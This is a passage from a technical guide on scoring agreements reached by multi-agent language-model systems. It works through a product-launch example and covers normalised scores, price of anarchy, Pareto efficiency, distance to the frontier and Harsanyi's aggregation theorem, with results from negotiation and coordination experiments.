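| Sales plan | 60 | 40 | 60% | 33% |
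| Even plan | 70 | 30 | 70% | 50% |
| Tested plan | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Thin plan | 30 | 70 | 30% | −17% |

The Thin plan's ratio of 30% looks like a weak success, although the company would have been better off with no deal. The normalised score avoids this problem because it is negative for every plan that is worse than no deal.

Ratios also depend on where zero is set. Suppose the company adds to V the $100,000 that it earns from existing customers under all five outcomes. The Thin plan's ratio rises from 30% to 130/200 = 65%, and the Even plan's from 70% to 85%, though the agents have done nothing differently. The normalised score stays the same, because the constant cancels in each subtraction. A change of units also leaves it the same, because the units cancel in the division. An added constant doesn't affect the difference either, but a change of units does. The Even plan's difference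 goes from 30 to 30,000 if the company counts in dollars instead of thousands. The normalised reward in the menu experiments of Wang and colleagues is a ratio, despite its name, and it equals the normalised score only if failing to reach a deal is worth zero.

The difference, which researchers often call *regret*, is the right figure when the principal wants to know how much money is at stake, and it can be summed over repeated decisions. In the contribution game of Shi and colleagues, a coordinator running on DeepSeek-V3.2 had to learn the players' hidden preferences over 20 episodes. Its total regret was 0.36 when it tracked them with explicit probabilities and favoured informative choices, compared with 18.27 for a coordinator that kept its beliefs as text.

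The normalised score is hard to interpret when the best plan is only slightly better than no deal. If deadlocks went to a manager, making V(d) $95,000, the Even plan would score (70 − 95)/(100 − 95) = −500%. This is correct, since the agents lost five times what they could have gained, but the $25,000 loss is easier to understand. If no plan is better than no deal, V\* = V(d) and the score is undefined, so the evaluator should instead record whether the agents walked away.

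### The price of anarchy

Game theorists compare selfish behaviour with the optimum using the *price of anarchy*, which is the welfare of the best outcome divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, and welfare is usually the sum of the players' payoffs. When the two self-driving cars both take the motorway, their payoffs total 6. The best possible total is 8, so the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33.

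The price of anarchy describes a game and its worst equilibrium, while the three scores describe one agreement that actual agents reached. Researchers can often prove a limit on it for a whole class of games without observing any play. But adding a constant to every payoff changes this ratio too. If each car earned 10 more on every route, the drivers would face the same choice, but the price of anarchy would fall to 28/26, or 1.08. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that this matters for road tolls. Planners use the measure to guide tolls, yet drivers' costs often stand for preferences whose zero and scale are arbitrary.

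*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) proposes an invariant version of the price of anarchy. Each player's payoff counts only as a gain over a baseline outcome, and welfare is the product of the gains, with weights if some players matter more. In the paper's example, the ordinary price of anarchy is 6/4 = 1.5. Multiplying one player's payoffs by three leaves the equilibrium the same but changes the ratio to 13/8, or 1.63. A prisoner's dilemma produces these figures if both players get 3 when they cooperate and 2 when they defect, and a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other 1. Tripling player 1's payoffs moves the best total from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which player 1 defects alone (12 + 1 = 13). The ratio of products is 9/4 before the change and still 27/12 = 9/4 after it.

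A single principal's V has its own unit, so an evaluator needs only the subtraction, which the normalised score already includes. Multiplying becomes relevant when the evaluator has to build V from several parties' utilities and has no common scale for them.

### What the solver is allowed to know

A solver given information that the agents could not have had sets a standard that nobody can meet. In the launch, nobody knows in advance whether a break-in will happen. A solver given that information would skip the security test in the 80% of cases without a break-in, yielding $110,000, and run it in the rest, yielding $100,000, for an average of $108,000. The Tested plan scores only (100 − 40)/(108 − 40) = 88% against that average, even though it is the best decision anyone could have made at the time.

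A fairer reference for agents with one principal is the best plan given everything the agents knew between them. If agent i has information Iᵢ, this is the plan that maximises

E[V(x) | I₁, …, Iₙ].

The company can tell its agents to share what they know, so it can fairly hold them to this standard. If some information must stay private, such as medical records, the evaluator should give the solver only what the agents could legally share.

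Experiments do not always use this reference. In the menu task where guests' tastes are described in ordinary language, Wang and colleagues define 100 as the best menu given the guests' true preferences. The descriptions can be incomplete, so agents that pool them perfectly may still fall short of 100. Shi and colleagues' simulated ride-hailing service has a similar limit, because drivers accept or decline trips by hidden rules that the reference dispatcher knows. The reference dispatcher reached a utility of 38.9, and a dispatcher that assumed nothing about the drivers reached 11.1. A third, which learned from the drivers' earlier answers, reached 27.6, closing 59% of the gap between the other two. Some of the remaining 41% reflects evidence that the learning dispatcher did not yet have, so that figure overstates how badly it used the evidence it had.

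### Private information and incentives

When agents have different principals, they may have good reasons not to share, and the evaluator must also keep the two sides' results separate. In haggling games, Shi and colleagues compute one optimum for the joint payoff and another for the side they are testing. The price only moves money from one side to the other, so a tough negotiator can earn more than its share at the joint optimum. The joint optimum therefore does not cap one side's payoff.

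Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that self-interest and private information can put even the joint optimum out of reach. Their theorem concerns a seller who owns one indivisible item and a buyer who may want it. Giving up the item costs the seller c, and having it is worth v to the buyer. The conditions are these:

- Each party knows its own number and only the probability distribution of the other's.
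- The two numbers are independent, and each has a continuous distribution with positive density throughout an interval.
- The two intervals overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and money enters their utilities one for one.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium that meets all three requirements: the item changes hands exactly when v is greater than c; neither party, whatever its v or c, expects to lose by taking part; and no outsider adds money.

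This is because the seller gains by overstating c and the buyer by understating v. A procedure can remove both incentives by charging the buyer only c and paying the seller v, so that each receives the whole gain from trade. But a third party then has to supply the difference, v − c. If both numbers are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6. Entry fees cannot fund it, because a buyer with v = 0 or a seller with c = 1 never trades and would refuse to pay.

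In this uniform case, we can calculate the loss that the theorem implies. The best procedure that needs no subsidy trades only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Its average gain is 9/64, which is 84% of the 1/6 that full information would yield. An evaluator who marked two self-interested agents down for capturing only 84% would be blaming them for a loss that no negotiating skill could prevent.

The theorem does not apply if every possible v is higher than every possible c, because a fixed price between the two ranges then always produces the right trade. It also does not justify a failure to make the right trade when one company owns both sides, because the company can order both to reveal their numbers and does not care which of them pays.

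The supply contracts of Liang and Xu also fall outside the theorem. Only the buyer's demand is private, and it has just two possible levels, with a mean of 80 or 40 units and a standard deviation of 10. A contract fixes a quantity q and a payment. The payment cancels when the two profits are added, so the joint surplus depends only on q:

60 × E[min(demand, q)] − 30q,

where 60 is the retail price and 30 the production cost. The surplus is highest when demand is as likely to exceed q as to fall short of it, that is, at the mean. This gives about 2,161 for a high-demand buyer and 961 for a low-demand one.

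Besides this full-information optimum, Liang and Xu compute a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers by the rules of probability. Before discounting for delay, equilibrium play captures essentially all the surplus, so private information prevents almost no worthwhile trade here. It does delay some deals, because when the seller makes the first offer, a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counter-offer in the second round. Equilibrium play therefore takes 1.25 rounds on average and captures 96.4% of the surplus after discounting. The language-model agents captured 66.2% in a main set of 2,160 negotiations, which took 2.98 rounds on average. Equilibrium play would also have lost 3.6 of the 33.8 points they lost.

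The choice of reference also affects which cases look hard. The agents captured similar shares of the full-information optimum whether the buyer opened (66.7%) or the seller did (65.8%). Equilibrium play would have captured 100% when the buyer opened and 92.9% when the seller did. Relative to equilibrium play, the agents did a little worse when the buyer opened (67%, compared with 71% when the seller opened), because they wasted time in a situation that rational players would settle at once.

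Agents can still do better than the equilibrium. Two agents that revealed the buyer's demand and signed immediately would capture 100%, even when the seller made the first offer. The equilibrium is a suitable benchmark for agents that each look after their own side, but it is too low for agents whose common principal can ask them to be candid.

### A language model with all the information

Some experiments give one language model everything the separate agents knew and use its plan as a baseline. This is useful, but the plan can be well short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues tested centralised models on 180 tasks for which an integer-programming solver had found the optimum. Without tools, GPT-5.1 averaged 97 out of 100 on menus with numerical data, 91 on menus with descriptions and 92 on task allocation. Qwen3-32B averaged 11, 18 and 1 on the same three kinds of task.

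Sometimes the single model does worse than a team. With a solver and a calculator available, a centralised GPT-4.1-mini averaged 45 on task allocation, while a team of agents running on the same model averaged 68, even though each agent had only part of the information. The standard errors were 6 and 5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the centralised model's score had been used as the optimum, the team would have scored 152%. Wang and colleagues think the discussion gave the agents an opportunity to notice and correct mistakes, since the centralised model answered only once.

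Agents with access to a solver can still make worse decisions than the solver proposes. In GPT-5.1's teams, the solver's last proposal on task allocation averaged 97, but the teams' final decisions averaged 76 and never exactly matched the proposal. The agents preferred to do the calculation themselves.

Shi and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall in a game about choosing a pub, where the players do best if they go to the same place. A language model read every player's statements and planned for all of them in a single call, and an exact search over the possible choices gave the optimum. After five scenes, the centralised methods had lost 0.6 to 0.75 units of payoff relative to the optimum, while agents that decided separately had lost 1.9 to 2.0. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6, the planner sometimes sent the two players it controlled to different pubs. An evaluator without the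 exact search would have used those plans as the standard.

### Robots that settle conflicts without messages

In their robot study, Sinishaw and colleagues scored agents against both an exact optimum and a simple rule. They generated 100 maps of 20 by 20 cells, each with 15 to 30 obstacles, two to six robots and as many goals. The score was the number of steps until the last robot reached its goal. Every agent saw the whole map and a table of all distances, ranked the goals, and sent its ranking to the others once. When several robots wanted the same goal, each agent named the robot that should have it, without further messages. If they all named the same robot, it got the goal. If they disagreed, they waited a step and tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the program chose at random.

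The optimum comes from listing every assignment and taking the one with the shortest longest journey, which for six robots means 720 assignments. It averaged 13.17 steps. A greedy rule, which sends each robot to its nearest goal and settles ties in favour of the lower-numbered robot, averaged 16.11. Seven models ran five times on each map:

| Method | Mean steps | Share of the greedy-to-optimal gap closed |
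|---|---|---|
| Optimal assignment | 13.17 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.74 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13.78 | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 14.26 | 63% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 14.77 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 15.37 | 25% |
| Greedy rule | 16.11 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.07 | −33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.36 | −43% |

The last column is calculated like the normalised score, but with the greedy rule as the baseline instead of no deal. It separates the methods much better than a ratio does. Dividing the optimal number of steps by the number taken gives 96% for the best model and 82% for the greedy rule. These figures are close because every robot has to cover most of the distance however well the team plans.

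The robots never negotiate, as the title indicates, which limits what the result means for agreements. They all have the same objective and the same information, they run on copies of the same model, and none has a reason to hold out for a better goal. The study therefore tests *tacit coordination*, whether agents can guess what their counterparts will choose. It gives no evidence on whether a sales agent and an engineering agent with different objectives would find the best plan.

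Much of the 81% also comes from the rankings. Sinishaw and colleagues reran each trial with the same rankings but gave every disputed goal to the lowest-numbered robot. Gemma 4 E4B's rankings led to 14.37 steps, which closes 59% of the gap, so the agents' decisions about conflicts added about 21 points. Agents can also agree often and still fall well short of the best plan. Copies of Qwen2.5-VL agreed at the first attempt in 95.9% of conflicts, nearly as often as copies of Gemma, but their rankings produced more than twice as many conflicts, and they closed only a quarter of the gap.

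The means leave out trials that had not finished after 100 steps. Gemma 4 E4B had no such trials and the greedy rule had ten. Counting those ten as 100 steps each would raise the greedy average to about 17.8 and the model's share of the gap from 81% to 88%. Leaving out failures made the agents look worse here, but it would make any method that fails often look better than it is.

### Averaging over many cases

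An evaluator can average the scores of many agreements in two ways, which can give very different results. Suppose the agents gain $30,000 out of a possible $60,000 in one negotiation and $540,000 out of a possible $600,000 in another. Their normalised scores are 50% and 90%, so the mean score is 70%. Adding up the money first gives $570,000 out of $660,000, or 86%. The 86% is the share of the available value that the agents captured, which is what the finance department wants to know. The 70% is better for judging how agents do in a typical negotiation, since it gives each case the same weight.

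A single case with little to gain can distort the mean of the scores. If the agents lose $5,000 in a third negotiation where they could have gained at most $1,000, that negotiation scores −500%, and the mean falls from 70% to −120%. The pooled figure falls only from 86% to 85%. An evaluator who wants to weight cases equally can use the median instead, or report cases with very little to gain separately and in money. The robot study's 81% is a pooled figure because Sinishaw and colleagues average the steps before comparing them, so maps with a large gap count for more.

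An average score also needs a measure of spread. GPT-4.1-mini's teams averaged 12 out of 100 on Wang and colleagues' numerical menus, but only eight of the 60 menus were feasible. Those eight averaged about 90, and the other 52 scored zero. A principal would respond to this pattern very differently than to 60 menus that each scored about 12.

To compare two methods, the evaluator should run both on the same cases and work with the difference dⱼ in each case j. Benac and colleagues do this with every method and their no-negotiation baseline. For n cases, the standard error of the mean difference is

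SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Some games offer much larger payoffs than others, and pairing removes that variation because it affects both methods.

The uncertainty is still large with few cases. On five games from the climate exercise, the best method tested raised the total payoff by 26.6 over no negotiation, with a standard error of 9.8. For five cases, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about −1 to 54, so it narrowly includes zero gain. The second-best method gained 18.9. Judging whether the best one is really better requires the paired differences between the two methods, which the separate standard errors do not give. Without V\* for these games, one also cannot tell whether 26.6 is most or only a small part of what the parties could have gained.

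The robot study ran 500 trials per model on only 100 maps, five per map, and runs on the same map tend to give similar results. Treating the trials as 500 independent cases would make the standard error too small. The evaluator should average the runs on each map first and then calculate the spread over the 100 maps.

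## Pareto efficiency: checking whether the agents left gains unused

Scoring a plan against the central optimum requires V. An evaluator who knows only the agents' utilities can still check whether the agents overlooked a plan that was better for one of them and no worse for the others. Economists name this check after Vilfredo Pareto.

### The test

A plan y *dominates* a plan x if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every agent i and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one. A plan is *Pareto efficient* if no available plan dominates it, and the utilities of all the efficient plans make up the *Pareto frontier*. *Weak* efficiency requires only that no available plan is better for every agent. Suppose the launch had a version of the Sales plan without the extra staff for engineering, worth 9 to the sales agent and 1 to the engineering agent. This version is weakly efficient because no plan gives the sales agent more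 than 9. It is not Pareto efficient, because the Sales plan also gives the sales agent 9 and gives the engineering agent 2.

To test an agreement x, the evaluator searches for the plan y that maximises

Σᵢ (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)), subject to uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every agent i.

If the maximum is zero, x is efficient. If it is positive, y dominates x and is itself efficient, because any plan that dominated y would also meet the constraints and have a higher total. *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021) points out that y is efficient in a test of this kind.

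The Thin plan is worth 3 to each agent, so its constraints exclude the Sales plan, which gives engineering only 2. The Tested plan adds 1 for each agent, a total of 2, and the Even plan adds 2 for each, a total of 4, so the search returns the Even plan. The Even plan also dominates the Tested plan. No other plan meets the constraints for the Sales plan or the Even plan, so only these two pass.

The test uses only each agent's own ranking of the plans. Doubling one agent's utilities changes the size of the total but not whether it is zero, so the agents' utilities don't need a common unit. If V depends only on the agents' utilities and rises with each of them, a dominated agreement gives the principal a lower V than the plan that dominates it, whatever the weights. This condition doesn't hold in the launch, because V also depends on break-ins, which neither agent's utility includes.

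### Which plans are available, and who knows what

The result depends on the list of plans. Adding a plan can make an efficient agreement inefficient, but it can't make a dominated agreement efficient. A search through a sample of plans can therefore prove that the agents missed a better plan, but not that none exists.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate 11-week catering contracts. They traced the Pareto frontier by maximising one side's expected utility while guaranteeing the other a minimum, and repeating this for different minimums. In the launch, this method gives the Sales plan when engineering is guaranteed 2 or less, and the Even plan when it is guaranteed more than 2 and up to 5. No plan can guarantee engineering more than 5.

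They drew one frontier for contracts with fixed terms and another for contracts with clauses for mishaps, such as a lower payment after a short delivery. Contracts with these clauses could reach higher utilities at the same reliability, so a contract can be efficient among fixed contracts but inefficient once clauses are allowed. When prices and deliveries were certain, the models' contracts were fairly efficient, and some lay on the frontier. In one highly uncertain environment, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models seldom added clauses for mishaps unless the prompt encouraged them to.

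Uncertainty causes another problem when the agents have different information. Suppose the sales agent thinks there is a 90% chance of strong demand and the engineering agent thinks there is a 10% chance. They add a clause that moves one point of utility from engineering to sales if demand is strong, and one point the other way if it is weak. Each expects to gain 0.8 points, so the clause is an improvement for both by their own estimates, but it is only a bet and creates nothing for the company. The evaluator should compute both utilities from the agents' pooled information, as it does for V.

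### When almost every plan passes

If two parties bargain only over a price, every price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum is efficient, because any change helps one and hurts the other. Some prices outside that range are efficient too. The agent that sold its owner's car for $11,500, which was $500 below her minimum, made an efficient deal if the buyer valued the car at more than $11,500, because a higher price or no sale would have been worse for the buyer. An evaluator therefore has to check individual rationality separately. The efficiency test does detect a failure to trade when some price would have suited both sides.

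Adding agents usually makes the test easier to pass. If each of n agents is equally likely to prefer either of two plans, independently of the others, the probability that one plan dominates the other is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 50% for two agents, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, counted the efficient options in random problems with ten yes-or-no decisions. Fewer than 5% of the options were efficient with two objectives, about 50% with seven and above 99% with 20. If each objective belonged to one agent, a group of 20 could pass by choosing at random. The share of efficient plans is lower when agents have similar objectives and higher when their objectives are opposed.

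The share of deals that are Pareto efficient means little without the share that chance would produce. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated both in *Mind or Message?*. Pairs of agents negotiated job offers and supply contracts with five issues and five options per issue, and the researchers listed all 3,125 possible packages. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was efficient, while a random package that both sides would accept was efficient 1.1% of the time. On one issue in each negotiation, both sides wanted the same option, but 76.6% of the deals missed it, about as often as a random acceptable package would have.

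On another measure, the agents did better than chance, losing 20.5% of the available joint value compared with 24.1% for random acceptable packages. A pass-or-fail test doesn't show this improvement because it counts a deal just short of the frontier as a failure, the same as a terrible one.

### Efficient for the agents, but not for the company

Passing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for a plan to be good for the principal. The Sales plan passes, but it is worth $40,000 less to the company than the Tested plan, which is the best plan for the company and fails. An evaluator who followed the test and replaced the Tested plan with the Even plan would cost the company $30,000.

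People also make agreements at the expense of someone who is absent. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School calls this "parasitic value creation", and Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* illustrates it with two cancer drugs that sold slowly. Merck sold them to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the prices at least tenfold while Merck kept making the drugs under contract. Both firms gained, and Merck avoided the bad publicity of raising the prices itself. The sale was a Pareto improvement on the old arrangement if only the two firms are counted.

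*Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 458 people in which negotiators achieved better joint results with their counterparts than they did for outsiders affected by the agreement, even though they could have helped the outsiders without giving anything up. The difference disappeared when the outsiders' gains rose with the negotiators' own. The company in the launch is in a worse position than these outsiders, because the security test lowers each agent's utility by one point.

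Zhang and colleagues propose measuring results for everyone affected as well as for those at the table. Applied to the launch, this means counting the company as a third party, with V as its utility:

| Outcome | Sales agent | Engineering agent | Company, V ($ thousand) | Efficient for the agents | Efficient for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 40 | No | No |
| Sales plan | 9 | 2 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
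| Even plan | 5 | 5 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Tested plan | 4 | 4 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Thin plan | 3 | 3 | 30 | No | No |

The Tested plan now passes, because no other plan is worth as much to the company. The Thin plan still fails, because the Even and Tested plans are better for all three parties. A plan with a higher V than every other plan always passes the three-party test.

But the test still doesn't choose between three plans whose values to the company range from $60,000 to $100,000. The Sales plan passes only because it gives the sales agent such high utility. If the agents' utilities matter to the company only through V, the company can choose by V alone and doesn't need a three-party test. The test is more useful when the principal can rank plans but cannot put a value on them. It also makes sense when the agents' utilities stand for interests that count in their own right, such as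 those of engineers who would have to work the overtime. Someone must then decide how much of V to give up for those interests, and the efficiency test can't settle that.

### Distance to the frontier

To distinguish near misses from bad deals, an evaluator can measure how far an agreement lies from the nearest efficient plan:

distance(x) = the smallest value of √(Σᵢ (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x))²) over all efficient plans y.

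By the agents' utilities alone, the Tested plan lies √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 from the Even plan, and the Thin plan lies √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 from it. This distance measure is older than language-model agents. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* used it to score the programs in a 2014 negotiation competition. Gangster, the program with the highest utility for itself, was slightly further from the frontier on average than another program, Agent M.

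Unlike the pass-or-fail test, the distance depends on how the evaluator scales the utilities. For example, suppose there are two more launch plans, one worth 3.5 to sales and 5 to engineering, the other worth 5 to sales and 4 to engineering. Both are closest to the Even plan, at distances of 1.5 and 1, so the second looks better. If the evaluator divides the sales figures by 9 and the engineering figures by 5, so that each agent's utility runs from 0 for no deal to 1 for its best plan, the distances become 0.17 and 0.20, and the first plan looks better. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) raise the related objection that averaging distance scores across parties with different frontiers can unintentionally favour some parties.

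An agent might also refuse the nearest efficient plan. A plan worth 5.5 to sales and 2 to engineering is closer to the Even plan than to the Sales plan, but sales would lose half a point by moving to the Even plan. To measure what the agents could have gained by consent, the evaluator should search only the plans that dominate the agreement.

A *tolerance band* lets near misses pass. *Approximate Proper Efficiency in Vector Optimization via Benson's Approach* (2023) defines a version in which, restated for utilities, a plan passes unless another plan gives every agent at least ε more and some agent more than that. With ε = 1, the Thin plan fails, but the Tested plan passes because the Even plan gives each agent exactly 1 more. Setting ε to 0 restores the ordinary test.

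This band can accept wasteful plans. A plan worth 8.5 to sales and nothing to engineering would pass at ε = 1 because no plan gives sales a full point more, even though the Sales plan would give sales half a point more and engineering 2 points more. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) uses a simpler band for buyers and sellers whose shares of the surplus can add up to at most 1. It counts outcomes within 0.05 of the line where the shares add up to exactly 1, which Claude, the most successful model, reached 21.2% of the time. The width of the band determines how much waste the evaluator ignores, so the evaluator should fix it in advance and state it in each agent's units.

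### Agents that know what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, measured both the distance to the frontier and the distance to the Nash bargaining solution. Their agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each agent's utility was a weighted sum with random private weights, on a scale from 0 for the worst feasible contract, which also served as no deal, to 1 for the agent's ideal. In some conditions, the agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. In some, they also had to write a trade plan before each offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. Each condition had 100 trials with Qwen3-235B:

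| Condition | Distance to frontier | Distance to Nash solution | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side informed | 0.084 | 0.240 | 5% |
| Neither side informed, with trade plans | 0.095 | 0.255 | 5% |
| Both sides informed | 0.053 | 0.228 | 13% |
| Both sides informed, with trade plans | 0.058 | 0.207 | 20% |

Without trade plans, information reduced the distance to the frontier by 0.031, about 3.6 standard errors. The distance fell by a similar amount, from 0.109 to 0.074, when the experiment was repeated with DeepSeek-R1. The distance to the Nash solution hardly changed, so agents can waste less and still divide the gains about as unevenly as before. The trade plans did not bring the deals closer to the frontier.

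The distances look small partly because the scale starts at the worst feasible contract. If each side could get 0.3 elsewhere and the scale started there, a distance of 0.084 would become 0.084/0.7 = 0.12. The averages also leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counted as a distance of more than 0.42, the informed pairs would do worse on average than the uninformed ones. The true distance for a failure is probably larger than 0.42, since failure gives both sides 0 and the average deal between uninformed agents gave the buyer 0.65 and the seller 0.45. It is less clear that information causes failures, because in a separate experiment with the same two conditions, 13% of uninformed pairs and 14% of informed pairs reached no deal.

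That experiment also included negotiations in which only one side knew the other's priorities. When only the seller did, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The agents had understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, when informed buyers expressed beliefs about the seller's main priorities in their reasoning, they were right more than 70% of the time. But agents often conceded what the other side wanted without getting anything they valued in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it, within $1,000 on average. The final price followed the first price anyone named much more closely than it followed either side's weights.

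*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in repeated negotiations among five parties, one of which secretly wanted no agreement. The other agents identified it within a few games. Their trust scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the prompt explained how to use the scores. Such guidance may not be enough for bargaining over many terms, because the informed car dealers and buyers already had instructions to demand something in return for each concession. Agreement is also easier to reach than efficiency. In the five-party games, a deal needed only four votes, so some of the added deals may have left the fifth party worse off than no deal.

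## Adding up the agents' utilities: when the sum stands for the goal

Both the Sales plan and the Even plan pass the test for Pareto efficiency, so an evaluator needs something else to choose between them. One option is to add up the agents' utilities. *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

and it is unweighted if every weight wᵢ is 1. The *efficiency ratio* is the welfare of the agreement divided by the highest welfare of any available plan. The solvers that find the central optimum can also find that plan, with W in place of V.

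### The sum depends on the units

| Outcome | Sales agent | Engineering agent | Sum | Efficiency ratio | Sum with engineering × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Sales plan | 9 | 2 | 11 | 100% | 15 |
| Even plan | 5 | 5 | 10 | 91% | 20 |
| Tested plan | 4 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 16 |
| Thin plan | 3 | 3 | 6 | 55% | 12 |

The Sales plan has the highest unweighted sum. But the engineering agent's scale was arbitrary, and its utilities multiplied by 3 would describe the same preferences. With that change, the Even plan has the highest sum, 20, and the Sales plan drops to third, behind the Tested plan. The Sales plan loses its lead once one unit of the engineering agent's utility counts for more than 4/3 units of the sales agent's. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities never changes which plan wins, but it changes the efficiency ratio.

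A common remedy is to rescale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as for the distance to the frontier, and then add them up. In the launch, the Even plan then scores 1.56 and the Sales plan 1.40, whatever units the agents started with. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives this rule from axioms and defends it with an example about five kindergarten children. In one outcome, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The four prefer the extra toy, so the first outcome wins a vote. But if each child's scale runs down to that child's own death, one more toy is a tiny fraction of the scale, and the sum is higher for the cure.

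Rescaling also means that a plan nobody chooses can change which plan wins. Suppose the agents could cancel the launch and spend the quarter on old repairs, which is worth 0 to sales and 10 to engineering. The evaluator now divides engineering's utilities by 10. The Sales plan scores 1.20, the Even plan 1.06 and the cancellation 1.00, so the Sales plan wins again. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and warns that people can manipulate such a ranking by changing how an irrelevant option is valued. Peitler and Schlag offer two versions of the rule, one that sets the scales using the plans currently on offer and another that uses every plan possible in the setting. The wider list keeps the ranking stable when a plan becomes unavailable, but someone has to decide what belongs on it, preferably before seeing any agreements.

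### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, V has to be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the premises in roughly this form:

- Each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. An agent does so if it can compare any two lotteries, its ranking has no cycles, small changes in probability don't cause jumps, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged.
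- The principal also ranks lotteries by expected value, with V as the value of each outcome.
- The principal respects unanimity. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the principal. If at least one agent prefers the first lottery and none prefers the second, the principal prefers the first.

It follows that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

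The proof starts with two lotteries that give every agent the same expected utility. They must have the same value to the principal, so V can depend only on the agents' utilities. A lottery between two plans gives each agent the average of its two utilities, weighted by the odds, and gives the principal the average of the two values of V, weighted the same way. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. Some weights could be zero or negative if the principal respected only unanimous indifference, but respect for unanimous preference allows all of them to be positive.

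The launch breaks the unanimity premise because both agents prefer the Even plan to the Tested plan, while the company prefers the Tested plan. With non-negative weights a and c, the Even plan scores 5a + 5c and the Tested plan scores 4a + 4c, so the Even plan scores higher unless both weights are zero.

Negative weights don't help either. A lottery with an 80% chance of the Even plan and a 20% chance of no deal gives each agent an expected utility of 4, the same as the Tested plan, so no formula that uses only the agents' expected utilities can distinguish the two options. But the lottery is worth 0.8 × $70,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 = $64,000 to the company, which is $36,000 less than the Tested plan.

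The theorem can also be used in reverse to detect a false premise. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) constructs a social utility for three people that is not a non-negative combination of their own utilities, and infers that it must violate the unanimity condition. An evaluator can rule out every weighted sum with positive weights by finding one pair of plans that all the agents rank one way and the principal ranks the other.

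Harsanyi was writing about people, whose unanimous preferences arguably deserve respect. A company has no such reason to respect a unanimous preference among its software agents, because they exist to serve its goal. The company should expect the premise to hold only if the agents' objectives together cover everything it cares about.

### Objections and replies

The theorem does not determine the weights. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that, even if all its premises hold, the theorem supports only a weighted sum, because separate rankings of lotteries provide no common unit for different people. This is a serious gap when the agents have different principals, but a single principal can set the weights from its own valuations. In the launch, the values of no deal, the Sales plan and the Even plan imply b = 40 and weights of about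 1.14 for sales and 4.86 for engineering. The remaining plans can then be used to check the formula. It predicts $64,000 for the Tested plan and $58,000 for the Thin plan, but their true values are $100,000 and $30,000, so the company should reject it.

Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that a sum of utilities might not be a sum of well-being. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Expected-utility theory then assigns a larger rise in utility to the first $500 than to the second. Sen and Weymark argue that this describes an attitude to risk and need not show how much good the money does. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. Mongin and Pivato accept that the critics have shown that the scales of utility and well-being could differ, but argue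 that further axioms can link them.

The theorem applies to an agent's ratings only if the agent is indifferent between, for example, a plan it rates 5 out of 10 and an even chance of getting a plan it rates 10 or one it rates 0. A language model's ratings may not meet this condition.

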